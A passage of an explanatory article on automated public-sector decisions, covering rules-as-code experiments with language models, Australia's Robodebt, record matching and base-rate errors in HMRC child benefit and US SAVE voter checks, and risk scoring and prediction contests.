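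This is good evidence that written rules can support a public service that people use every day, but it covers only a modest part of the job. Fifty of the models determine which legal regime applies to an activity, and the other 45 check whether an application or notification meets the submission requirements. None of them decides whether to grant the permit, which may require an authority to weigh competing interests.

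The rule counts also overstate the amount of legal reasoning. Roughly half of the tables pass a value along unchanged, a convention that marks the stages of processing. Of the 24 regime models that Graus could test fully, 17 contained a placeholder input that is always false, which produces a constant result where one would expect a decision. The government has shown that it can operate many shallow rules reliably enough to publish them. It is less clear whether the same approach would work for a law as entangled as the nationality act.

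### Whether coders agree about what a law says

All this assumes that competent people will write roughly the same rules from the same text. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this with the speed limit, a law that seems to leave nothing to interpret. They gave 52 programmers a record of a car's speed during a drive and the limits along the route, and each wrote a program to issue tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the number of tickets varied even though everyone had exact data. According to Shay and colleagues, it ranged from none at all to one for every reading above the limit.

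A program can issue hundreds of speeding tickets or none for the same drive, depending on how it defines an offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver travels at 52 in a 50 zone for five minutes. If each reading over the limit is an offence, the driver gets 300 tickets. If an unbroken stretch of speeding is one offence, the driver gets one, but slowing to 50 for a second halfway through would make it two, even though the driver spent less time speeding. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the driver gets none. According to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the problem had not come up before because a police officer with a speed gun cannot follow a car continuously, so nobody had needed to decide how many offences a continuous record contains.

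The programmers also had to choose between enforcing the letter of the law and tolerating minor infractions, as the law's purpose might suggest. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself.

One group of programmers worked from a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their programs differed less, although they still differed. Much of the disagreement was therefore about choices that someone with authority could have settled in advance. The programmers also had no legal training, so their results are a poor guide to what a careful public agency would produce and do not show that law cannot be coded.

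Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues dealt with the second problem by having participants with legal training independently code provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Their versions became considerably more alike once the researchers introduced shared coding conventions and checks. But coding conventions could not resolve differences caused by features of the text itself, such as ambiguous syntax and references to other provisions. Resolving those required working out what a court would hold. Agreement between coders is also only a partial test of correctness, since two people who follow the same convention can make the same legal mistake.

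Shay and colleagues warned against leaving the coding of law to contractors, because apparently minor details require decisions by someone with rule-making power. Bovens and Zouridis had found the same in Dutch student grants. The practical answer is for an agency to have an official approve each interpretation and record the reason next to the rule, so that readers can distinguish what the legislature decided from what the agency added.

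### Language models as authors of rules

Writing rules by hand is slow and requires people who understand both the statute and the software. A language model might draft the rules once, and a rule engine rather than the model would then decide cases. A reviewer can check the draft for mistakes before the rule engine uses it.

Graus used the Dutch permit models to test how good the drafts are. He gave the language model GPT-5.1 the relevant legal articles and one example of a finished decision model, and had it write the rest. Some prompts also named the inputs and outputs of the official version, some labelled the actors and actions in the legal text, and some did both. GPT-5.1 made five attempts at each of 95 decision models with each of the four kinds of prompt, producing 1,900 drafts.

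Naming the inputs and outputs helped most, making the structure of the drafts 37 to 54 per cent more similar to the official versions, depending on the type of model. The labels on the legal text added little. An agency using a language model this way should therefore spend its experts' time on the second of the six steps, listing the facts and the possible results, before it generates any rules.

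A draft could resemble the official version in structure and still reach different decisions. For 58 of the 95 models, it was feasible to run both versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the two agreed on 51 to 53 per cent of combinations. The draft for checking the submission requirements for wind-turbine noise looked much like the original and had the right inputs, but it gave the same result only 30 per cent of the time. Reviewers judging by appearance would have preferred it to the draft for alarm installations, which had two decision tables where the official version had nine but matched it in every case.

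The test gives a rare combination of answers the same weight as a common one, so 51 to 53 per cent may overstate or understate the problem for real applicants. The placeholder inputs also lowered the score for the regime models, which rose from about 43 to 57 per cent without them. High agreement can also be misleading. In the wind-turbine table above, a program that always answered "no" would match 15 of the 16 combinations but miss everyone who has to notify.

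The attempts also varied a great deal. Counting only the best of five attempts at each model, 19 of the 58 matched the official version completely and 29 matched it on at least 90 per cent of combinations. GPT-5.1 could therefore often write a correct or nearly correct version, but it did not do so consistently. That is useful only if the agency can tell which draft is good. Graus could compare the drafts with the official versions. An agency coding a new law has no official version to use, but a good set of agreed test cases would eliminate most of the bad drafts before an expert reads the rest.

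The Beeck Center's experiments used messier rules, those for food aid (SNAP) and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Both vary by state. The experiments ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and mostly used GPT-4o, an older model. Even collecting the rules was difficult. California's food aid manual has 1,395 pages, and its Medicaid plan includes scanned pages with revoked policy crossed out in pen.

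When GPT-4o summarised such manuals, its summaries were mostly accurate but left a lot out. On a five-point scale, its summaries of food aid policy averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 for accuracy, depending on the state, and between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. A missing exception is harder to notice than a false sentence. The worst answers were also inaccurate. When asked for Georgia's general eligibility criteria, GPT-4o began with an age range of 53 to 59, apparently taken from a passage about a work programme.

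Extracting individual rules into a fixed template went better. The researchers wrote the template by hand, with slots for items such as the income limit for each household size. GPT-4o filled in every income and asset limit incorrectly when it relied on its training alone. With passages that a search tool retrieved from the official manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly for the three states tested. One of the remaining errors, about how long a household in Georgia stays certified, arose because the relevant passage was not in the collection the tool searched, and GPT-4o entered a wrong value instead of leaving the slot empty.

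In the last experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a program to determine whether a food aid applicant in Georgia had to register for work. With a simple prompt, it wrote a program that crashed because it used the applicant's school status without first collecting it. With detailed instructions, it wrote a better program that was still only partly correct. Errors accumulated when GPT-4o first summarised the policy, then outlined the logic, then wrote the code, an approach the researchers had expected to do best. The summary left out exemptions for some people aged 51 to 59, the outline exempted all carers without checking whom they cared for, and the final program did not run.

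These results are weaker evidence than the Dutch ones. The researchers had no test cases written by policy experts, and the two people who scored the summaries were not specialists in the states' rules. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. Even Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and gave it only one example, so a current model with reasoning switched on and more examples would probably do better. But Digital Government Hub and Graus recommend much the same process, in which experts define the structure, a language model fills it in, and experts check the result. Neither measured whether this takes less time than writing the rules by hand, and checking could take up the time saved, as editing did in Colorado.

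### Robodebt, a rule with no basis in the law

All of these checks test whether the code follows the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government running a program that did not. It used only division and a comparison of two databases, with no machine learning.

Australian benefits for people of working age depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Officials had long used differences between benefit and tax records to choose cases to investigate. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government automated much of the investigation. It asked people to explain the differences, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not produce payslips, the program divided the tax office's figure equally among the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt from the result.

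In a simplified example, a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June while earning nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
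| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |

She correctly received A$7,150. The averaging rule calculates her entitlement as A$1,625, which creates a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing and reported her income truthfully. The arithmetic is correct, and the program would produce the same debt every time. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount each fortnight, but people on benefits are especially likely to have lost a job, found one or worked irregular hours.

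A single agreed test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the problem. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. The proposal still went to Cabinet without a plan to change the law. The government did not stop raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, when it also conceded in a Federal Court case that such a debt was invalid.

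The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised the scheme for shifting the burden of proof onto recipients, many of whom could not reconstruct their old earnings, and it heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also blamed ministers and senior officials who had failed to establish that the scheme was lawful or had continued to defend it. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them.

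When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had to repay the roughly A$751 million it had collected, and it agreed to cancel the rest. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led the claimants to reopen the case and argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, which would bring compensation to A$587 million on top of the refunds.

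## Matching records across government databases

Record matching means comparing two databases to find entries about the same person, or entries that contradict each other. Public bodies do this every day without AI, usually for something helpful, such as filling in a form or confirming that an applicant qualifies. Each Robodebt case also began with a comparison between two databases. The figures in them often differed, but the harm came from what the government did after the comparison.

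### Paying a benefit without an application

Estonian agencies exchange data through X-Road, which the government introduced in 2001. The population register, the tax board and the health insurance fund each keep their own records, and X-Road carries requests and answers between them. When an official needs a fact from another agency, a server at the official's agency sends a signed and encrypted request to a server at the other agency. The second server checks that the two agencies have agreed to this kind of request and returns only that fact. Both servers log the exchange. An agency can learn that a child lives at a certain address without holding a copy of the population register.

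Every resident of Estonia has a personal code that the main registers share, so programs rarely have to work out which of several people with the same name a record describes. The law also discourages agencies from collecting facts that another register already holds. Each fact therefore has one official source, and any correction or mistake there reaches every agency that later requests the fact.

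Estonia needs only registers, rules and arithmetic to offer family benefits and prefill income tax returns. When a birth is registered, the Social Insurance Board's software looks up the parents and any older children and calculates which benefits the family can receive. The parents then confirm the board's offer and choose a bank account for the payments. Dutch child benefit also starts from the registration of a birth. For income tax, the tax board fills in the return from what employers and others have reported, and the taxpayer corrects or approves it.

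Mistakes in this kind of matching usually do little harm. If the register lacks a child, the family gets no offer but can still apply. If an offer contains an error, the parents see it before any money is paid. But linked registers make it easier to watch people or single them out, and some governments have used registers to persecute people. Estonia lets residents see in an online log which agencies have looked up their data, though this protects only those who check it.

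### Deciding whether two records describe one person

The simplest method is exact matching, which links two records if they contain the same identifier. It works well in Estonia, but many databases share no identifier. Airline passenger lists, for example, do not contain British National Insurance numbers. Many American states collect only part of a voter's Social Security number, according to ProPublica. The last four digits have 10,000 possible values, so in a state with 18 million voters, an average of 1,800 voters share each value.

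A program could instead require the name, date of birth and address all to agree, but it would then miss anyone who had moved or married, or whose name a clerk had misspelt. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, published the standard alternative in 1969. Their method gives each field a weight according to how strongly it suggests that the records describe the same person. It needs two probabilities for each field:

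- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the records describe the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they describe different people.

If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(*m*/*u*). If it differs, its weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Here are some invented values:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
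| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.57 | −4.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 14.26 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | 9.64 | −2.32 |

A shared date of birth is the strongest evidence that two records describe the same person, because two strangers seldom have the same one. Different postcodes are only weak evidence against a match, since people move.

Suppose a benefits record and a register entry have the same surname and date of birth but different postcodes. The total weight is 6.57 + 14.26 − 2.32 = 18.51. Because the weights are logarithms to base 2, this evidence multiplies the odds of a match by 2^18.51, or about 373,000. If the register contains 10 million people and the person appears in it once, the odds rise from about 1 to 10 million to about 0.037 to 1, a probability of less than 4 per cent. The probability is still low because about five strangers among the 10 million people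 will share both the surname and the date of birth.

If the postcode agrees too, the total rises to 30.47 and the probability to over 99 per cent. An office using this method sets two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person to examine. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this procedure leaves the fewest pairs for people to examine.

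Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or differ independently. Twins who live together have the same surname, date of birth and postcode, so they would score 30.47 despite being different people. The probabilities also vary between groups. A name transliterated from another alphabet is more likely to be spelled in different ways, so one set of weights will miss more true matches among immigrants than among people born in the country.

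A program may link records to the right person but retrieve a fact that is years out of date or does not answer the office's question. The matching score measures only whether the records belong together, so it cannot be used to detect either problem.

### Why rare cases produce so many wrong flags

Most checks for fraud or ineligibility look for something uncommon, and its base rate (how common it is among everyone checked) strongly affects how many flags are right. Suppose a country pays child benefit to 6.9 million families, and 0.5 per cent of them have emigrated without reporting it. The benefits office matches its list against travel records. The match finds 90 per cent of the families who have left and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of those who have not. The number of families is Britain's, and the other figures are invented.

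| | Emigrated | Still resident | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 34,500 | 6,865,500 | |
| Flagged by the match | 31,050 | 34,328 | 47% |
| Still flagged after a second check | 30,429 | 6,866 | 82% |

The match makes a mistake about only one resident family in 200, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. This is because there are 199 resident families for every one that has left. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the match finds and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags:

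precision = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same match would have a precision of 90 per cent if 5 per cent of families had emigrated, but 8 per cent if only 0.05 per cent had. An agency that tests a match on a group with many known cases and then runs it on the whole population should therefore expect a much larger share of its flags to be wrong than in the test.

The last row of the table adds a second check, such as a search for recent wages from a local employer. It removes 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 2 per cent of the right ones, which raises precision to 82 per cent. The office misses 621 more families who have left. If each costs £1,400 a year, the annual loss is about £870,000. In return, 27,462 resident families avoid an enquiry, at a cost of about £32 each. The second check has to use a different source, because searching the same travel records again would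 mostly repeat the same mistakes.

### Child benefit and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, ran a match of this kind. Once parents claim Child Benefit, they do not have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad. In 2021 HMRC began discussions with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find such families. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, recounts the history in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

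Both departments knew that the records did not prove someone had travelled. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who cancelled or missed their flights. The Home Office therefore advised HMRC to use the records only as a starting point for further enquiries.

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned details of 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system for evidence of continuing work in Britain and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It found 2,245 of them ineligible.

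That was 61 per cent of the enquiries, compared with 50 per cent in HMRC's other child benefit investigations. Counting the matches removed by the payroll check, it was 54 per cent of all those HMRC investigated. About 1.1 per cent of the sample turned out to be ineligible, and, as a rough estimate, the match wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the rest. The payroll check removed only 27 per cent of the wrong flags, a far smaller share than the second check in the invented example, partly because the payroll system does not cover self-employed people.

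The true precision may have been lower, because HMRC also stopped payments to people who did not reply. Some of them may have been living in Britain but had not opened the letter or could not gather the documents.

The process changed in three ways before the first full rollout, which began in August 2025. First, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end. The check required judgement, and HMRC considered it too complicated for the temporary workers it had hired because the experienced tax credits staff it had planned to use were not available in time. Second, claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. Third, the Home Office accidentally searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

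The longer period made a match much weaker evidence that a family now lived abroad. An absence within the past year is some evidence of this, but a family that was away four years ago may have come home long before. HMRC queried claims for children born after the supposed absence. The data also covered only flights, so a match could identify the right person and still be wrong about where they lived. Parents who flew out and came back by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. So could residents of Northern Ireland, about 800 of whom were in the first rollout, if they flew abroad and returned through Ireland across the land border.

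By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Calls rose sharply in the middle of that month, and newspapers and members of Parliament took up the complaints. Within a few weeks HMRC stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The outcomes as of April 2026 were:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
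| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Families removed by the payroll check in the pilot never knew that HMRC had considered them, but in the rollout such families lost their payments first. When the National Audit Office announced the findings, it reported that payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants had stopped without warning, but the two groups together come to 14,156, or 59 per cent of the total.

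The fall from 54 to 38 per cent only approximately measures the effect of the changes. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, which probably let some ineligible people pass. The simplified payroll check was also less strict than the original. But even if every confirmation was correct in the pilot and too generous in the rollout, HMRC had still stopped thousands of payments that searching its own records could have protected.

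HMRC also had good reason to continue. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and, on the pilot's figures, expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury normally requires. It estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, less than half the £128 million it had expected for the year. HMRC has not yet updated its forecasts or calculated the cost of fixing the problems. The £60 million estimate is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or several years of benefit for most families, so it depends on how long the payments would otherwise have continued. The National Audit Office encouraged HMRC to keep trying new methods but to control the risks much better.

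The second rollout began in March 2026 with only 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, added ferry and rail journeys, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland and families whose child was born after the absence. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. HMRC no longer requires letters from schools and doctors.

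A language model would not have fixed the main fault, because flight records don't show car journeys across the Irish border. A model might have helped temporary staff with the payroll check, where they had to interpret gaps in employment and distinguish wages from pensions. HMRC could have tested that on the pilot's cases. But it could also have waited for its experienced staff, and nobody had overall responsibility for that choice.

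### Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) is a roughly 40-year-old US federal database that officials originally used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and let states check their entire voter rolls, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Previously, officials had to search for voters one at a time, using an immigration number that states do not collect when people register.

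The new search checked Social Security's citizenship information first, then other databases if that did not show that the voter was a citizen. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica investigated the launch and reported that this order creates a problem for immigrants, who often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. Some of the most accurate naturalisation records were in the department's own files, but the system could search them only with an immigration number, which it could not always find.

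Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 were potential noncitizens. The state passed the names to its counties, which sent letters requesting proof of citizenship within 30 days. State law required the counties to cancel the registration of anyone who had not replied by then.

Some counties soon found citizens on their lists. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 people flagged proved they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The county could not establish the status of the other 58. In Travis County, the state's driving licence agency already had proof of citizenship for 11 of the 97 people flagged. The Washington Times (2026), citing a filing by county officials, gives 65 for the same county, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.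 Across the 97 counties that supplied data to the Tribune and ProPublica, more than 5 per cent of the people flagged turned out to be citizens.

The state sent out the names without first checking the licence agency's records. It requested that check in May 2026, and the agency finished in about six weeks. In September the state reported that 578 of the people flagged were citizens, according to KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). The state also referred 117 cases of possible illegal voting for investigation. For 506 of the 578, SAVE gained access to passport data only after Texas ran its search, according to La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas* (2026). Most of these errors therefore seem to have come from missing or outdated information rather than from confusing one person with another.

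SAVE wrongly flagged only 578 of about 18 million voters, or one in 31,000. An earlier attempt in 2019 had produced 95,000 names, many of them naturalised citizens whom the state had flagged using outdated data (The Texas Tribune, 2025). But because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare, even this low error rate meant that at least 21 per cent of SAVE's flags were wrong, a precision of at most 79 per cent. Precision may have been considerably lower, since the published totals do not show the status of the other 2,000 or so people flagged.

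US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, reported that the system was 98 per cent accurate in 2025, down from 99 per cent the year before, and lowered its target from 99 to 97 per cent. The Washington Times explains that these figures apply only to manual checks by staff, not to the bulk search. When the dispute over SAVE reached the Supreme Court in September 2026, the government had not published how often the bulk search wrongly flags citizens. A document obtained by ProPublica shows that, of the voters SAVE had checked by late August 2025, it identified 96.3 per cent as citizens and 0.04 per cent as noncitizens, and could not settle the status of another 3.1 per cent.

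Texas officials defended the process. Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, told counties to investigate each case rigorously. Her office also pointed out in *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* that voters could regain a cancelled registration immediately by showing proof of citizenship, even at a polling station. According to The Texas Tribune, Christina Adkins, the state elections director, told county officials that her office had expected the licence records to add little because the licence agency already used SAVE. Checking them by hand would also have left counties less time before federal law restricted mass removals ahead of the March primary. She later said that most of what SAVE had supplied matched the licence records, the Tribune reports.

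Her account of the delay is reasonable, but the calculation looks wrong in hindsight. Checking the 2,724 names took six weeks, and citizens spent months off the rolls because the state had not done it first. Not every county investigated rigorously, either. The head of the state's association of county election officials estimated that smaller counties had removed 75 to 80 per cent of the people on their lists for not replying, according to Truthout's *Ruling Halting Trump’s Hunt for Noncitizen Voters Won’t End Ongoing Probes*.

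Missouri went further and told counties to bar flagged voters while the state verified the results. When it revised the lists in January 2026, the number flagged in St Louis County fell from 691 to 133. By then, local clerks had recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists, and one had found a man her own staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony.

In Georgia, SAVE identified about 2,500 potential noncitizens among nearly 8.2 million registered voters, but the state had already given most of them a pending status that required proof of citizenship before voting. AJC's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026) reports that a review combining SAVE with a state audit found about 430 possible noncitizens who had voted at some point in 30 years. The article also describes a Census Bureau match that identified 24,000 noncitizen voters among 128 million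 with "high confidence". A match that wrongly flagged just one citizen in 10,000 would produce about 12,800 names, more than half that total. The 24,000 cannot serve as a count of illegal votes until the bureau publishes a tested error rate.

### Court rulings and the 2026 election

In June 2026, Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the expanded version of SAVE. She found that it violated privacy and other laws and that the government had combined citizenship data it knew to be unreliable. On 25 September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend her order while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the order prevented checks on individual voters. Federal law allows these checks even in the 90 days before an election, when it bans most states from removing voters systematically. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying the majority had not considered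 the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

The 90-day rule limited the effect on the November election. According to The National Memo's *False Alarm! Trump's DHS Minions Find Nearly Zero Noncitizen Illegal Voters* (2026), larger removals could follow the election, and the Supreme Court is due to hear a case in December about the rule's scope. On 9 October, Sooknanan also struck down a separate Justice Department programme that collected state voter rolls, ran them through SAVE and told states whom to remove. Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026) notes that states remain free to check their own rolls.

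The Justice Department then demanded that California set aside the ballots of people on a federal list of suspected noncitizens. On 30 October an appeals court refused to order this. The next day, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, filed an analysis of the list's 20,930 names in a lawsuit against the administration. They could not find 8,880 of the names, or 42 per cent, on the state's current voter roll, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). They also identified at least 22 people on the list who appeared to be citizens. The analysis also relied on matching records, so some of the 8,880 may be registered under a different spelling. But an official with the same list would have had the same difficulty finding the right ballots.

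### When a record starts an enquiry and when it imposes a penalty

Brian Broderick, who leads the branch that runs SAVE, argues that it only gives states information and leaves them to decide what to do. His argument has some support, because Texas counties treated identical flags very differently. Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso County made enquiries about its 165 flagged voters and kept them all on the roll, citing the 90-day rule.

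The difference is largely in what happens to a wrongly flagged person who does nothing. Anthony Nel, a citizen in Denton County, received a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship, but his passport had expired. By the time he renewed it two months later, the county had cancelled his registration. He missed the deadline because of his paperwork, which was no evidence that he wasn't a citizen. Treating missing proof of citizenship as proof of non-citizenship is the same faulty inference that negation as failure produces in the case of the abandoned newborn.

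Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Utah could not verify the citizenship of more than 5,000 voters, many of them older people who had not needed documents when they registered. Over 4,000 who did not answer the state's letters received ballots that omitted state and local races. Matching is much safer when it is used to confirm citizenship than when a failed match counts against the voter. If a register shows that someone is a citizen, the office can leave that person alone, as SAVE allowed for 96.3 per cent of voters. If it does not, the person may still be a citizen, and the office needs to check another source.

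Having a person decide how to act on a flag does not ensure that anyone checks the flag first. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, had decided to suspend each payment. But the staff had been told to suspend payments when they opened an enquiry, and they had no payroll evidence to consult. In Potter County, Texas, election officials could consult the licence agency's records, which let them quickly confirm that three of the nine people flagged had proof of citizenship on file.

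Waiting for replies costs money. In the invented example, 30,429 families who had left the country were still flagged after the second check. Paying each of them for another month at £1,400 a year would cost about £3.6 million, some of which the office might recover. Suspending payments first would avoid that cost but cut off 6,866 families who were still entitled to the benefit. If the office gave a month's notice and four in five of those families replied in time, about 1,373 would lose payments. The office cannot keep paying every family that does not reply, because then anyone who had emigrated could keep the benefit by not answering. But it could search another register or try to telephone before it stops the money.

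Checking eligibility without matching can burden more people. HMRC compared its matching scheme with asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would have meant paperwork for 6.9 million families instead of tens of thousands. Matching that spares most people an enquiry can be worthwhile even when half its flags are wrong, as long as the enquiry is short and payments continue during it. Stopping payments without warning is much harder to justify at the same precision.

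Voting calls for even more caution, because a missed vote can't be restored. HMRC can restore a benefit with back payments, even if a family has missed its rent in the meantime. But nine citizens whom Fort Bend County, Texas, had removed from the roll were still off it during the March 2026 primary. Even an enquiry can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began in October. Those who were citizens were still entitled to vote, but Human Rights Watch warns that some may have believed otherwise and stayed at home.

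## Ranking people by risk and allocating scarce places

Record matching often produces more cases than an office's staff can examine, so the office has to decide which to examine first. Other offices have more applicants than places and must decide who gets one. Neither task requires a computer to read or write text. Offices usually rank cases with a statistical score and allocate places with a matching algorithm.

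### How to build a points score

Suppose the housing office in this example can check 500 of its 10,000 claims in detail each year. To learn where errors are common, its staff check 2,000 past claims chosen at random and find errors in 218. For each of three facts it already records, the office then counts the correct and incorrect claims with and without that fact.

| Fact | With it: wrong / right | Without it: wrong / right | Odds multiply by | Points |
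|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone joined or left the household | 80 / 120 | 138 / 1,662 | 8 | 3 |
| Income varies from month to month | 159 / 713 | 59 / 1,069 | 4 | 2 |
| Rent details are over two years old | 145 / 891 | 73 / 891 | 2 | 1 |

The odds of an error are 80 to 120, or 2 to 3, when a household has changed, and 138 to 1,662, or about 1 to 12, when it has not. The odds are therefore about eight times as high for households that have changed. If each point represents a doubling of the odds, a change in the household is worth three points, because 2³ = 8.

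In these figures, a claim with none of the three facts has odds of about 1 to 40. For a claim with *s* points:

probability of an error = 2^*s* / (40 + 2^*s*)

That gives 2 per cent for a claim with no points, 17 per cent for three points and 62 per cent for all six. An official could add up the points on paper. The office sorts the claims by score, and inspectors work down the list until they have used the year's 500 checks.

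Adding the points counts some evidence twice when two facts tend to occur together, for example if people with irregular work also tend to move in and out of shared flats. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates all the weights together, which largely corrects for this.

The random sample matters more than the arithmetic. If the office had used only claims that inspectors chose to check, the score would have reproduced their habits in choosing claims. If nobody suspected a certain type of claim, it would have looked free of errors because nobody had checked it.

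### Simple scores against complex models

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much predictions improve when a model learns from thousands of variables instead of a few. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth around 2000. Contestants received the data up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The 2017 contest drew 160 models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

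The organisers, who published the results in 2020, measured accuracy as follows:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors / the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only modestly beat a regression using four variables that an expert in the field chose.

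Because those six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes. They prepared over 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. They also compared each chosen model with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable. The median gain over that regression was 0.01.

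Some outcomes were much easier to predict. Predictions scored 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain over the single variable was only 0.06. The child's height was an exception, with a gain of about 0.3, but Cantrell and colleagues found that a simple model using just the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted it nearly as well.

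These figures come from half of the sample, about 2,100 families, because the researchers are keeping the rest for a final check. Complex models need many cases to learn from, so a sample this small handicaps them. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists the small sample as one of the explanations that researchers proposed after the Challenge. Others were incomplete theories of child development and the possibility that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

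*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in the Netherlands that tested the sample-size explanation directly. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some worked from a survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group also worked from government registers covering about 6 million. The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59. It found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked out had one. Training it on more than 100,000 cases barely improved its accuracy.

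The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the score, but after the researchers adjusted for this it was still 0.63. The survey's advantage seems to have come largely from one question, whether people intended to have a child and when. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey models beat it. The answer to that question predicted births about as well as the records of an entire country. A fraud office would find it harder to rely on such a question, because people have more reason to lie about undeclared income than about wanting children.

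The contest also showed that a simple score can perform much worse than a complex model. A regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored only 0.19 on the registers, a third of the best result. Ensembles of decision trees, an established machine-learning method much more complex than a sum on paper, won both parts of the contest. An office that uses a points score should fit a more complex model to the same data and compare the two on cases that were not used to build either. If the complex model is much better, the office has to decide whether the gain justifies a score that officials will find harder to explain.

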